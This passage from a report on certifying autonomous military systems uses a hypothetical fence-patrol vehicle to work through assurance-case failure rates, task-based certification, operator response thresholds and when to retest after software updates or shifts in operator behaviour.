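| The vehicle gives a correct alert within 1 second | 2,995 varied simulated faults without a failure, with displays checked against logs | 0.1% |
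| The operator sends the stop command within 20 seconds | 59 operators facing their first such fault, all successful | 5% |
| The vehicle halts within 5 seconds of the command | 299 stops on wet and dry ground, all successful | 1% |
| Operators respond as well after months of service as they did in the trial | None before release | No figure |

The three failure rates add up to 6.1%, so the case supports a success rate of about 94% if the two sub-claims without figures are true. Adding the rates does not understate the total failure rate, even if the failures are related. But each rate is a limit with a 5% chance of being wrong, so the engineers can be only 85% confident that all three are right.

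The table also helps the service decide where to spend money. Perfect alerts would reduce the total only from 6.1% to 6.0%. Testing 299 operators instead of 59, again with no failures, would reduce it to 2.1%.

The last sub-claim has the weakest support. The 59 operators knew that they were taking part in a trial, and none of them had spent six months watching vehicles that never went wrong. Adding more operators to the same trial would not fix this. The service could collect the missing evidence after release by staging unannounced faults in a safe area. Running two drills a year with each of 30 operators would produce 60 results, although these would be somewhat weaker evidence than results from 60 different people.

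Adding an automatic stop would make the claim depend less on the operator, but the engineers would have to rewrite the case with evidence about the stop.

Sparrow and colleagues note that the services already accept some equipment on arguments like this, fielding explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million. Showing by testing alone that the chance is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. But engineers understand fuses much better than they understand how a bored operator will behave, so the authority should be more sceptical of an argument about people that has so little testing behind it.

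An assurance case can make thin evidence look rigorous, because even a weak argument can be presented in a neat table. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to calculate when parts of the case depend on judgment. The authority can protect itself by asking someone outside the programme to look for flaws in the case, and by requiring the engineers to include failed trials and explain what they changed.

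### Releasing the system for some tasks first

Under task-based certification, the authority can approve the system for particular tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, rather than accepting or rejecting the whole system at once. The department recommends breaking complex tasks into smaller ones, testing each in realistic scenarios and withholding approval where the evidence is inadequate.

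The patrol's first certificate might allow it to operate only in daylight, on stretches of fence at least 200 metres from a road, and with an operator approving every challenge. At 2 metres per second, a lost vehicle would take 100 seconds to reach a road 200 metres away. Sending the command and halting the vehicle would take 10 seconds, leaving the operator 90 seconds to understand the problem and decide what to do, compared with 20 seconds on the original route. The restriction would partly make up for the weakness in the assurance case while the service runs its drills.

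Porter and colleagues recommend a similar approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. They compare it to the training of hospital doctors. The developers train the system in all its skills, but the service first releases only the least risky one, under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with the riskier skills. If those decisions prove sound, the service releases more skills and gradually reduces the supervision.

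On the patrol, the software could record whether it would have challenged each person without asking the operator. This produces realistic data at little risk. But if the software would have challenged someone and the operator didn't, testers still have to find out which decision was right, and they can't see how the person would have reacted. Because a recorded decision never endangers anyone, it also provides no evidence that an operator would have stopped a bad one.

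A certificate for a task also has to define where the task ends. A vehicle approved for daylight needs a rule for dusk, and somebody has to check that the vehicle or the operator applies it. Two tasks that are safe separately may be dangerous in succession, for example if the vehicle keeps its daytime speed after it starts a night patrol. Testers should therefore test the switch from one task to the other before they approve both.

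The department describes task-based certification as a move away from passing or failing individual requirements. That makes sense for a machine with many ways to complete a mission, but dropping the interface requirements would be a mistake. A vehicle with a misleading display could complete 50 patrols if the operator never had to notice a problem.

### Who sets the threshold

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. But the testing rules it reproduces in its guidebook set no pass mark for operators, such as how often or how quickly they must stop a bad action. In its account of task-based certification, the department asks for measurable results such as accuracy, time and safety, but again sets no required values.

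The department defends this approach to policy by arguing that numbers go out of date as technology advances, and that people start designing for the number instead of its purpose. For instance, if a policy required operators to respond within 20 seconds, a developer could comply by training them to press "stop" at every alert.

This is a good argument against using one number for every system, but each programme can still set its own. Twenty seconds is reasonable for a patrol vehicle 60 metres from a road but useless for two fighters approaching head on. The department also advises programmes to record, before deployment, how much risk they will tolerate and what range of behaviour they will accept. As with the non-inferiority margin, the authority should settle these limits before the final trials.

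### Retesting after release

The department says that traditional procurement assumes a system stays the same after delivery. But developers now update software every few weeks, and the people using a system have always changed over time. Testing after release is also the only way to observe some rare failures. Three vehicles that each lose their position once in 200 nights would produce five or six such faults in a year, giving testers far more to study than a month's trial.

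For autonomous weapons, policy requires developers to check that a software change hasn't degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can also order tests of each new or revised operating state. If a change affects which states can follow one another, the whole system may need another operational trial. The Pentagon recommends applying the same principles to other autonomous systems.

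The distinction is useful for interfaces because a change can mislead operators without adding a new mode. If a programmer changed the GO button in the earlier example so that pressing it in RETURN made the aircraft hold, an operator who remembered the old rule would be wrong about what the button does. The service would have to retrain and retest its operators.

The table gives likely triggers for retesting the patrol.

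| Trigger | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A software update | Operators may predict the old behaviour | Safety limits, and operators' forecasts in scenes where the behaviour has changed |
| New operators | They may have different training or experience | Handovers, with a sample of the new operators |
| A new mission or site | The mix of people, animals, weather and roads has changed | Displayed confidence, and the simulation's match with field results |
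| Learning in service | The software is no longer the version that passed | Each new version, before it reaches the vehicles |
| A change in how often operators reject outputs | The software or the operators may have changed | A random sample of the outputs that operators accepted |

Air Force Research Laboratory staff said they could change the X-62A's software and fly it again within hours because the aircraft's safety system would catch dangerous behaviour. That works for a test programme with safety pilots, but operators can't relearn how a vehicle behaves every few hours. The patrol could group its updates into one release every few months, except for urgent safety repairs.

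Vehicles with the same software can also fail in the same way at the same time, as Sparrow and colleagues warn. A service could reduce this risk by updating one vehicle first. The operator would then supervise two kinds of behaviour for a while, so the display should show which vehicle has the new version and the trial period should be short.

Software that keeps learning is the hardest case, because its developers may not be able to predict what it will do later. The simplest solution is to let it collect data while in use but not change its own behaviour. Engineers can then train a new version on the data, test it and release it like any other update. The software adapts more slowly this way, but the service always knows which version it has tested.

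Testers can track failures and bad decisions over time and use the trend to predict when the system will be ready for a harder task. The Department of Defense warns that most models for this don't account for changes in the environment. If the patrol's failures fell steadily from May to August, that trend would be poor evidence of how many to expect in January.

A change in how often operators reject the software's outputs is easy to detect but hard to interpret. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time, and operators reject 10% of its correct outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. They therefore reject 22% of all outputs, or 110 in a month with 500. Chance would normally keep the monthly total between about 82 and 138, so a fall to 80, or 16%, deserves an investigation. It could have two very different causes:

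| | Before | Software improves to 90% right | Operators become less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs rejected | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| All outputs rejected | 22% | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs | 6% | 3% | 12% |

The same fall can mean that accepted mistakes have halved or doubled. To find out which, testers could recheck 200 randomly chosen accepted outputs. They would expect to find about 7 mistakes if the software had improved and about 29 if the operators had become less careful.

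If the operators have become less careful, the service needs a safe way to operate while it retrains them or changes the display. It could withdraw the certificate for the riskiest tasks, such as patrols near the road, and continue the rest. If an update caused the problem, the service could go back to the previous version, but it would have to tell operators and give them some practice, because they may have got used to the new one by then.
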